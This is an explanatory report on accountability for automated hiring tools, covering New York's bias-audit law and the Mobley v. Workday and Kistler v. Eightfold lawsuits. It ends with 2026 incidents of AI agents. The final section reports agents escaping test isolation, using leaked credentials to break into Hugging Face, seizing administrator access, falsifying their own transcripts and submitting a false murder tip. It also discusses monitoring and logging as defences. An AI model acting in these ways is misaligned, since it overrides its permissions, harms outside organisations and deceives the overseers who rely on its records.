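| Women | 300 | 126 | 42% | 0.84 |
| Not stated | 100 | Not counted | – | – |

The women's ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84, just above four-fifths. The auditor must leave the other 100 people out of the calculation and may not use software to infer their sex, because the city forbids inferred data.

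In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues calculated how much such gaps could matter by assigning all the missing applicants to one group. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 126 ÷ 400 = 31.5% and the ratio would be 0.63. If the tool advanced them all, the rate would be 226 ÷ 400 = 56.5%, which is 1.13 times the men's. The published ratio of 0.84 could therefore come from a tool that strongly disadvantages women or from one that slightly favours them. The missing applicants will rarely all belong to one group, so the plausible range is narrower.

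Men and women could also be equally likely to score above the median but have very different chances of an interview if the retailer interviews only the top 5%. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to report differences across the whole range of scores, including at the cut-offs employers actually use.

The audits also cover only sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, leaving out age and disability. Auditors may omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups.

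### 391 employers and 18 audit reports

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search for audits and notices as a job applicant might. The search covered 391 employers, drawn at random from a list made up mainly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked everything the students found and emailed the employers in case the search had missed something.

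The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York, 14 had published a report and 12 a notice. These figures may be somewhat too high for employers of this kind, because the list included employers that a pilot study had already found to have audits. But the students never submitted an application and couldn't see notices that employers sent by email.

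A missing audit report doesn't prove an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, may have decided the law doesn't cover its tool, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have completed an audit and kept the result private, sent its notices by post or email, or posted the documents where they are hard to find. Only some of these are breaches, and an outsider can't tell which explanation applies. Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*. They counted the employers that had visibly complied and declined to estimate how many had not complied.

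*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) cites the study as finding that only 5% of employers posted "required reports", but nobody knows how many of the 391 employers studied were required to post one.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one type of job. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

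Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, always for a racial group or a combination of race and sex, which shows that some employers publish unfavourable results. In the earlier study, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, because each audit contains many ratios and a small share of low ratios can be spread over a large share of audits. The later sample was also much larger.

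In 83% of the audits, information about race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for well over half of them. When the researchers put all the applicants with missing information in one group, as in the example above, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28%. The second assumption is more realistic, though people who decline to state their race may well differ from people who state it.

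The source of the data was often a problem too. Employers may use an audit based on several companies' applicants if they contributed data themselves or are using the tool for the first time. The reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington for tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to share some underlying results. The law may allow this, but an applicant to JetBlue can't tell from such a report how the tool treats JetBlue's applicants. Auditors can also use test data when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so those scores couldn't show how the tool rates people.

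### What the state found when it checked the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Comptroller called this enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the state's auditors reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. These were only potential breaches, but a few borderline cases can't explain such a large difference.

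The complaints system also worked badly. When the state's auditors made test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including written procedures, staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

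Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in June 2025. DCWP has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November warning to clients, describes an agency with a larger budget, a new data analysis division and a commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. It lists algorithmic decisions, pricing and subscriptions among his early priorities, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. These changes make enforcement more likely, but a law firm that defends companies in such cases has a reason to emphasise the risk.

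### Why so few audits appeared

Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and its definition makes it easy to decide that it doesn't. Suppose two employers use the same tool. The first gives the tool's score a weight of 50%, experience 30% and a written test 20%. The law applies because the score counts for more than any other criterion. The second employer gives the score and experience 40% each, so it needs no audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. So few replies can't represent all 391 employers, but they show how employers use this discretion.

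Publishing an audit can also be riskier than withholding it. A single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500 (365 days at $1,500 a day). A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in one. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritise cases based on unequal outcomes, but workers can still sue. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) said that some clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit, as Wright and colleagues report.

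Even a willing employer may be unable to provide what an auditor needs. The vendor controls the model and its training data, and according to Sharma and Molamohammadi it can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. Job sites may hold the applicant data and have no duty to share it. The bias may also arise only when several parts are combined, such as a program that reads CVs, another that ranks them and a cut-off set by the employer, like the risk in the hospital's four linked systems.

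Finally, enforcement relied on complaints, which applicants were poorly placed to make. DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, but an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know that a tool was used. The law also gives applicants no right to sue over a missing audit.

### How well the defence of the law holds up

Supporters can point out that the law created work for auditors and made information public that would otherwise have stayed private. It may also make employers think about the tools they use. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Despite their criticisms of the law, the researchers think it is most likely to change the industry by prompting this kind of reflection.

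Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors in the market, three of which had produced 56% of the reports. But Groves and colleagues, who interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

The public record is a better argument, because without it nobody could have discovered the missing data or the random scores. But much of the credit belongs to the researchers who preserved it, because the city has no central collection and employers often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues had to drop one report from their study because it disappeared before they had saved a proper copy. They found no 2024 successor for 12 of the 25 reports from 2023.

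None of this shows whether the law has reduced discrimination. Even if fewer employers use hiring software, the people who replace it may be more biased, and the law doesn't require audits of their decisions. A better version would cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer gives the result, as Wright and colleagues propose. Gerchick and colleagues would also make employers file the audit with the city before using the tool. The city could then check whether a tool's audit was on file without waiting for a complaint.

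### Colorado's attempt to include developers

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 put duties on both developers and deployers. Sharma and Molamohammadi described it in spring 2026, after lawmakers had postponed its start from February to June of that year, so their account doesn't show what applies in Colorado now. The version they described required yearly impact assessments and gave companies 90 days to notify the state's attorney general after discovering discriminatory outcomes. It would have closed the most obvious gap in New York's law by giving vendors duties of their own. But it called for "reasonable care" without defining it and didn't specify what information an assessment needed, so an employer and a vendor could still have disagreed about which of them had to supply missing data.

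## Mobley v. Workday: separating the vendor's part from the employer's

New York City put the duty to arrange a bias audit on employers, partly because it couldn't regulate software companies based elsewhere. In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued one such company, Workday, in San Francisco under much older discrimination laws. Large employers use Workday's software to collect and process job applications. Mobley sued only Workday, not the employers that rejected him.

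The court's rulings so far concern whom applicants can sue and for which part of a hiring decision, and who must produce the evidence. The court has not yet fully considered whether Workday's tools discriminate, and nobody has proved that they do.

### The claims and the tools

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday from 2017 on and got none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Another was for a Hewlett Packard job whose requirements matched the contract work he was already doing there.

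A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that software made the decision, but it doesn't show whose criteria the software applied. Software can reject someone just as fast when it applies a rule the employer set, such as a required licence.

The surviving claims rely on *disparate impact*, which means that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent. The plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify the practice they are challenging and show that it caused the disparity. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing about a harmful effect is not the same as intending it. The case now has four named plaintiffs and covers race, age, disability and sex.

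They challenge three features:

- **Candidate Skills Match** compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low.
- **Spotlight** measures how well an application fits a vacancy.
- **Fetch** suggests past applicants to recruiters.

Workday acquired the Spotlight and Fetch features when it bought HiredScore in 2024. Each employer decides whether to turn them on. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which could reproduce old biases. Workday disputes this and says its tools use qualifications, not protected characteristics.

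### When a vendor counts as the employer's agent

Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), Mobley had not said whether the tools used only employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms "or some combination of the two". His second complaint argued that employment law should apply to Workday, a software company, because it was an employment agency, an indirect employer, or an agent of the employers.

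Lin ruled in July 2024 that Workday is not an employment agency, because it doesn't find workers for employers. Mobley had found the vacancies himself. But she accepted that Workday could be an agent. Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and she held that a company can be an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants. She therefore didn't have to decide whether Workday was an indirect employer.

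Workday argued that the word "agent" only makes employers liable for what their agents do. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, had indeed refused to hold individual supervisors liable. Lin replied that a supervisor has limited resources and works under the employer's close control, and that neither was true of Workday.

She also described a hypothetical vendor that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who are unaware of this. The employers would not be discriminating intentionally, so if the law did not cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

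Lin's other main argument drew on an older case about a pension administrator whose mortality tables led to higher payments for men. An appeals court had held the administrator liable as the employer's agent. Lin wrote that, under Workday's reasoning, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculations.

This reasoning is convincing, because the effect on the applicant is the same whether a contractor's staff or its software does the work. But Lin was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she had to treat Mobley's allegations as true. Workday can still try to show that employers never delegated the decision.

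An employer remains responsible for functions it delegates, even when the vendor is also liable. The vendor's liability doesn't always depend on the employer's, either. In *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, the lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe a June 2026 ruling on the plaintiffs' claims under California law. Judge Lin held that Workday would be directly liable for its own part in the hiring process, even though it acted on an employer's behalf.

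### A vendor's score and an employer's cut-off

Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the software company takes no part in the decision. She applied the same distinction in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), which let Mobley invite other people to join his age discrimination claim.

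To join the lawsuit, a person must be at least 40 and have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application without recommending it. The employer must also have received the result, unless the software rejected the applicant automatically. People are not included if an employer screened them only on criteria it chose itself, even if Workday's software applied those criteria.

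Many real decisions combine the two. The table applies the court's definition to five hypothetical applicants, all over 40.

| What happened | Part of the age claim? |
|---|---|
| The employer's own filter rejected everyone without a required licence | No |
| The AI rated the applicant "low", and a recruiter saw the rating and rejected them | Yes |
| The AI rated the applicant "low", and the employer had set the system to reject that rating | Yes, but the court has not divided responsibility |
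| The AI rated the applicant "low", and the recruiter ignored the rating | Yes for now, though harm would be hard to show |
| The AI rated the applicant "low" after learning from the employer's past choices | Yes for now, but Workday may argue that the bias was the employer's |

The third case is probably the most important, because neither company fully controls the result. Suppose a vendor's tool rates equal numbers of men and women for the same kind of job, and the employer then decides which ratings are good enough.

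| Employer advances | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Strong" only | 30% | 18% | 0.60 |
| "Strong" or "good" | 60% | 51% | 0.85 |
| Everyone except "low" | 80% | 76% | 0.95 |

The ratings are the same in every row, but the result fails the four-fifths rule only when the employer's cut-off is strict. No cut-off would produce a gap if men and women had the same distribution of ratings, so the vendor should answer for the gap in the ratings, even though it could blame the employer's cut-off. The employer should answer for choosing a cut-off without checking its effect. To check that effect, the employer needs the results for each group, and the vendor needs to know which cut-off its customer uses.

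Strydom places more responsibility on the employer in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (2026), written for the New Zealand firm Lex Praxis. Strydom argues that a tool running on settings an employer chose is the employer's practice, and advises employers to record which features they turned on and why. The advice is good. The argument is fair for the licence filter but less so for a rating whose workings the employer can't inspect, because choosing a cut-off doesn't give the employer control over how the vendor produces the rating.

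### Where the evidence is

To apply the court's distinction to a real rejection, someone has to find out what the AI and the employer each did. Workday runs the software, but under its standard contract, employers own their applicants' data. As CDF Labor Law (2026) explains, a party to a federal lawsuit only has to produce what is in its "possession, custody, or control".

In 2025, Lin thought Workday could probably retrieve enough data to notify people who might join the age claim. But in May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to hand over the applicant data. Workday's contracts allow it to open a customer's data under a court order. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Beeler found that this clause did not give Workday legal control of the data, because the company has no right to obtain it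 whenever it wants.

Lin sent back the question of whether Workday at least possessed the data, since they are on its servers. According to Strydom, the court decided in July that it did not. The data are in separate, password-protected accounts, and Workday's contracts prohibit it from freely accessing them.

The restriction protects applicants' privacy by keeping Workday from browsing every CV its customers receive. It also means the plaintiffs have to ask each employer separately for the data. Some employers that received subpoenas told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday instead. Beeler encouraged the parties to work together on a solution.

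| Record | Who has it | Position in the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Which employers turned on the AI features | Workday | The court had Workday prepare a list |
| An applicant's rating | The employer, in its Workday account | Plaintiffs must ask the employer |
| Age, race, sex or disability | The employer, if it collected them | Plaintiffs must ask the employer; graduation year may indicate age |
| Workday's bias tests of Candidate Skills Match | Workday | Confidential legal advice |
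| Demographic reports on Workday's own staff | Workday | Workday must produce them |

The plaintiffs proposed letting people pick from a list of all Workday's customers, but Workday objected that this would harm its customers and its own competitive position. According to HR Dive, the court instead arranged for a third-party administrator to receive a list of the employers that had enabled the AI features and use it to check who could join.

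Beeler also refused to order Workday to hand over the data from its bias tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege applied. Workday had mentioned the tests in a public fact sheet, but she held that disclosing their existence did not waive the privilege. The company can therefore keep citing the tests in its public defence, and applicants have no way to check its claims about them. In *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026), Sellers quotes the company's statement that it "rigorously" tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups.

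Maatman and colleagues advise companies that use AI in hiring to have their lawyers direct bias tests so that the tests stay privileged. A company that does this may test more honestly because it has less to fear from a bad result, but only the company can use the resulting record. Local Law 144, by contrast, requires an employer to publish a summary of its audit.

Some of the gaps in the evidence are the plaintiffs' fault. In *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Lin noted that their lawyers had received a customer list in October 2025 but had sent no subpoenas by January. She wrote that the evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel".

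Tracing one applicant's rejection would require at least four facts: whether the feature was on, what rating it gave, how the employer's settings used the rating, and whether a person then reviewed it. Workday can usually supply only the first without the employer's consent.

### Two stages that pass and a total that fails

Even with complete records, it can be hard to tell which company caused a disparity. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to an employer. A vendor's tool screens them first, and those who pass take the employer's written test.

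| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the vendor's screening | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 425 of 1,000 (42.5%) | 0.85 |
| Then pass the employer's test | 250 of 500 (50%) | 187 of 425 (44%) | 0.88 |
| Pass both | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 187 of 1,000 (18.7%) | 0.748 |

Each stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the whole process fails it. The overall ratio is the product of the other two:

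*0.85 × 0.88 = 0.748*

If two stages were equally biased, each would need a ratio of at least 0.894, the square root of 0.8, for the combined ratio to reach the 0.8 threshold. Three stages with ratios of 0.90 would each pass alone, but their combined ratio would be 0.729, which fails.

If women had passed both stages at the same rates as men, 250 of them would have reached an interview, 63 more than did. If only the vendor closed its gap, 500 women would pass the first stage and 220 the second, a gain of 33. If only the employer closed its gap, the gain would be about 26. The remaining four or so women would get an interview only if both companies closed their gaps, so their lost interviews can't be assigned to either company alone.

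Closing either gap alone would also satisfy the rule. The overall ratio would rise to 0.88 if the vendor closed its gap and to 0.85 if the employer did, so each could reasonably argue that the other should act. A plaintiff who sued only the vendor might be able to attribute only the 0.85 to it. The employer would find it harder to disown the overall 0.748, because it chose the whole process and can't avoid responsibility by delegating part of it.

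### When the combination causes the harm

Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that bias in hiring systems comes from the way components interact, so each company may believe it complies with the law while the combined system discriminates. The two-stage example supports this conclusion, but the bias there had a simpler cause than interaction, since each stage had a measurable gap and the gaps added up.

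They also make the stronger claim that a program that reads CVs may be unbiased by itself and still contribute to discrimination once a company connects it to a ranking program. Suppose the first program leaves out part-time jobs. An audit of its rejections would find no bias, because it rejects nobody. The ranking program counts years of experience, and would do so accurately with complete records. The harm depends on the combination, which underrates people who have worked part-time for many years, who are more often women.

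The paper reviews research and regulations but doesn't test a working system, so it doesn't show how often either kind of harm occurs. It also goes too far in claiming that no single organisation could see enough to audit the combined system even if all of them cooperated. In the two-stage example, the employer can calculate the total of 0.748 from just the number of men and women who passed each stage, without examining the vendor's model. Finding the cause of the part-time problem would take more information, including the CV reader's output. The companies could supply that if they cooperated, but the harder problem in *Mobley* is that they have little reason to do so.

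Four of their remedies can be tested on these examples:

- **Audits of the whole system** would catch both problems, because auditors would follow applicants from the first stage to the last. This is the most useful proposal. The rules would have to name the stage at which to measure the result, which Sharma and Molamohammadi find unclear in current regulations.
- **Disclosure by vendors** of how they approach fairness would help an employer ask better questions. It would not reveal the 0.748, since the vendor would truthfully report 0.85.
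- **Continuous monitoring** would catch changes between yearly audits, such as an updated CV reader or a new cut-off.
- **Documentation along the chain** would show who set each cut-off and which version of each program was running.

All of these require someone who has both the duty to combine the results and the right to see them. The employer is the obvious choice, because it owns the applicants' data and can change the process. Its contract with the vendor would have to guarantee it access to the test results it needs, in a form that the vendor's lawyers can't later withhold.

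### The motions before the court

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them sue as a class, on behalf of everyone in the same position. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the group bringing the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) quotes Workday calling itself a software vendor that "made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. Workday argues that recruiters and managers decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine its role one job at a time. More than 11,500 organisations use its software. Two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and each customer configures them separately.

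Bot Mutiny cites a Reuters report that the plaintiffs' lawyers did not immediately respond to requests for comment on these filings. Their existing case already answers the main point by arguing that Workday's AI takes part in the decision when it rates and ranks applicants, even if an employer makes the final choice. In 2025, Workday argued that it doesn't recommend anyone, but Lin found the plaintiffs' argument enough to let the age claim proceed. In March she will apply a stricter standard and look at the evidence.

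Workday's argument about individual employers has some merit. As the cut-off example showed, the same ratings can produce a ratio of 0.60 at one company and 0.95 at another, so a single figure for all employers could mislead. But whether the ratings themselves differ by age or sex is a question about Workday's product, and a court could examine it for many employers at once. The court could then account for each employer's settings when calculating damages.

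The company also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the age claim. This is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, who have to show that the practice affected them, because an employer may have turned a feature on without it scoring a particular application. But the scores that would show who was affected are in the employers' accounts. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, but the data the plaintiffs had obtained contained no ages. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation, a weakness that the missing ages alone don't explain.

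Another of Workday's arguments is less persuasive. According to Workday, applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Columbus' BIN 1230 attributes to a Workday witness figures of more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers through Workday Recruiting in 2024, or about 13 applications per offer. At that rate, most people would report rejection or silence from any employer. A useful comparison would measure whether older applicants do worse, relative to younger ones, at employers that enabled the features than at employers that did not.

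The age claim also has a legal weakness. Workday argues that federal age discrimination law allows only employees, not job applicants, to sue over disparate impact, and it can cite two appeals courts elsewhere in the country. Lin disagrees, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the question to the Ninth Circuit immediately. A later appeal could still end the claim for all 15,000 people without any court deciding whether the tools are fair.

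If Workday wins in March, people could still sue individually, but few could afford the experts and subpoenas needed to prove a statistical pattern. The ruling may therefore decide, in practice, whether anyone examines the tools.

### Kistler v. Eightfold and the right to see a score

Another lawsuit over hiring software, *Kistler v. Eightfold*, relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law on credit reports and background checks. The applicants who sued argue that a score a hiring software company compiles about an applicant is a *consumer report*, just like a background check. Under this theory, they would not have to prove that the score was biased.

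If a court accepts the theory, the company that produces the scores will have to take reasonable steps to make them accurate, and will have to show people their files on request. An employer will need an applicant's permission before obtaining a report, and will have to give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. The definition is likely to be the main obstacle, since a vendor can argue that it only processes an employer's own data and doesn't supply reports about people.

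Success would do much more than *Mobley* has so far to help someone trace a single rejection, because the applicant would get the score without a subpoena. But a woman could not tell from an accurate copy of her "fair" rating whether the tool rated women lower than men. Someone would still need the other applicants' results to find that out.

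## The AI agent incidents of 2026: tracing an action to someone responsible

Workday's software rates applicants, and a recruiter or an employer's setting then determines what happens to them. An AI *agent* can take that last step itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that uses AI to choose and take actions towards a goal without a person approving each one.

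*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* separates the goal, which the user sets, from the means, which the agent chooses. The agent may call on other programs or agents, and can make payments or change files directly. Asking the agent afterwards why it did something is of limited use, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation that may have nothing to do with how it reached the decision, so investigators need a record made while the agent was working.

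Small error rates also add up over many steps. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions on a task, and each has a 99.9% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others. The chance that all 200 are acceptable is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one task in five would include an action a careful person might have refused to approve. An agent that runs without approval for each step needs a person watching it who can stop it.

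### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws: a research model for internal use only and a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but some got past the controls, found login details that other people had left exposed online, and used them to break into Hugging Face, the site for sharing models.

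METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and were looking for other ways to get a passing score. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

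Outside researchers wrote the test with the impossible tasks, and the agents exploited flaws in a program made by the software company JFrog. But OpenAI trained the models, reduced their safeguards and ran the test on its own computers, so control was much less divided than in the triage case. The harder problem was finding out that OpenAI's agents were involved at all. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

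| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team notices an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to the security test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal software store |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests |
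| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert reveals agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the incident |

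OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day or so of the last alert, but 23 days after the alert of 27 June. The staff who investigated in June had already found the message board, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that it existed or why it mattered. Cobbe and colleagues describe an accountability horizon between organisations, and something similar existed within OpenAI.

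Until OpenAI and Hugging Face compared records, Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it, and OpenAI had not identified the victim of its misbehaving test. Neither company could have made the connection alone. OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among its agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the address of one of OpenAI's servers in its own investigation.

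OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' actions and written reasoning. The most serious alerts now go to staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, though it is easier to detect an incident whose course is already known. Better monitoring also wouldn't have been enough on 27 June, when the alarm was genuine and staff understood roughly what had caused it, but the test continued. OpenAI also plans to specify who may decide to stop an activity and which behaviour staff must report upwards, which deals more directly with that failure.

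### What the records allowed investigators to reconstruct

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included each agent's actions and written reasoning. They could trace how the work spread by matching each message to the agent that sent it. One agent had sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, and some of those agents had passed parts of the work on to others.

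This is far more than most accident investigators have, but METR found several weaknesses in the records:

- The transcripts gave no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- Many transcripts had small gaps, often because an agent's working environment had been reset.
- At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries that agents had created, in which the recorded result of a command was not the real one. The examples found were small trials, but more skilful ones would have been harder to notice.
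- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. METR thought it unlikely that they had changed the messages but couldn't rule it out.

An agent should not be able to write to its own log, because linked hashes can't reveal that an entry was false when it was written.

The transcripts were also too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents whose judgement was worse than their own. Even a perfect transcript would identify only the agent that assigned the work. An agent can't be fined or dismissed, so identifying it is just a step towards finding the people who set its task and kept it running.

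METR did not examine those people's decisions. OpenAI set the dates of the investigation and agreed seven questions with METR, most of them about the agents' behaviour. The scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned improvements, so no independent investigator asked why the test had continued after 27 June. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. METR reported that no redaction had removed anything important to its conclusions, except where noted. It also admitted that, while drafting and editing, it had kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

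### Claude on real websites

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its records of more than 141,000 security test runs and found that three of its models had compromised systems at three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Two of the organisations had not noticed, and might never have found out without Anthropic's logs.

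Anthropic ran these tests with a specialist company, Irregular, so control was divided. A misunderstanding between the two left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they had no internet access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Apparently neither company had confirmed that the environment was disconnected, the single fact on which the test's isolation depended. Anthropic also faulted the models, which it found had tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to take harmful actions to complete a task.

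SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes a case from January 2026 that Anthropic disclosed only in September because its initial review had missed a separate batch of transcripts.

Anthropic engaged METR to investigate these incidents on broader terms than OpenAI had offered. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information.

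In October, Anthropic reported some less dramatic incidents involving ordinary websites. The best-known happened on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Associated Press, 2026). One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of the killings. In another case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

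Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on 7 October that its AI had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip, which had been marked as spam. The police called the incident "unacceptable", TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* reports. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

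In Philadelphia, a model submitted a tip through a public form while doing a task Anthropic had set, which involved acting on strangers' websites. It did not have to break into anything. The harm was small, but a detective could have spent days on the tip, and the police would have had no easy way to trace it to Anthropic.

### What a usable record contains

To trace an agent's action to someone responsible, investigators need at least the following.

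| Element | What it establishes | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Which of many running copies acted | OpenAI's agents shared one login for the software store |
| Person or organisation | For whom the agent acted | Philadelphia police learned this from Anthropic after 81 days |
| Permissions | What the agent was allowed to do | Anthropic's test was meant to have no internet access |
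| Actions | What it did, in what order | OpenAI's transcripts lacked times for individual actions |
| Model version | Which model ran, with which safeguards | OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards |
| Approvals | Who let it start or continue | On-call staff advised on 27 June that the test need not stop |
| Means of stopping it | Who can halt it, and how quickly | OpenAI is building a tool to stop whole groups of tests |

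The approvals come from people rather than the agent, so they may exist only in a chat message or a phone call and are easy to neglect. They matter most for accountability, because investigators with a log of every command but no approvals may learn how a break-in happened without learning who has to justify it.

Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical protocols can confirm that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. They propose a registry that ties each AI system to at least one identified legal person, and machine-readable legal rules that a program checks before the agent acts. The responsible person could withdraw the agent's authority, and organisations would admit only registered agents.

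A registry could have helped in Philadelphia if the police website had asked agents to identify themselves. It would have helped less at Hugging Face, where the agents looked like ordinary users because they used other people's login details. Blycha and colleagues say that one limit of their framework is participants who are outside it, and the proposal still needs testing in practice.

The Decoder reports that soon after the break-in, METR more modestly proposed that AI companies systematically log all such incidents and that independent researchers ideally investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. This requires no new technology, but it depends on companies' willingness to open their records.

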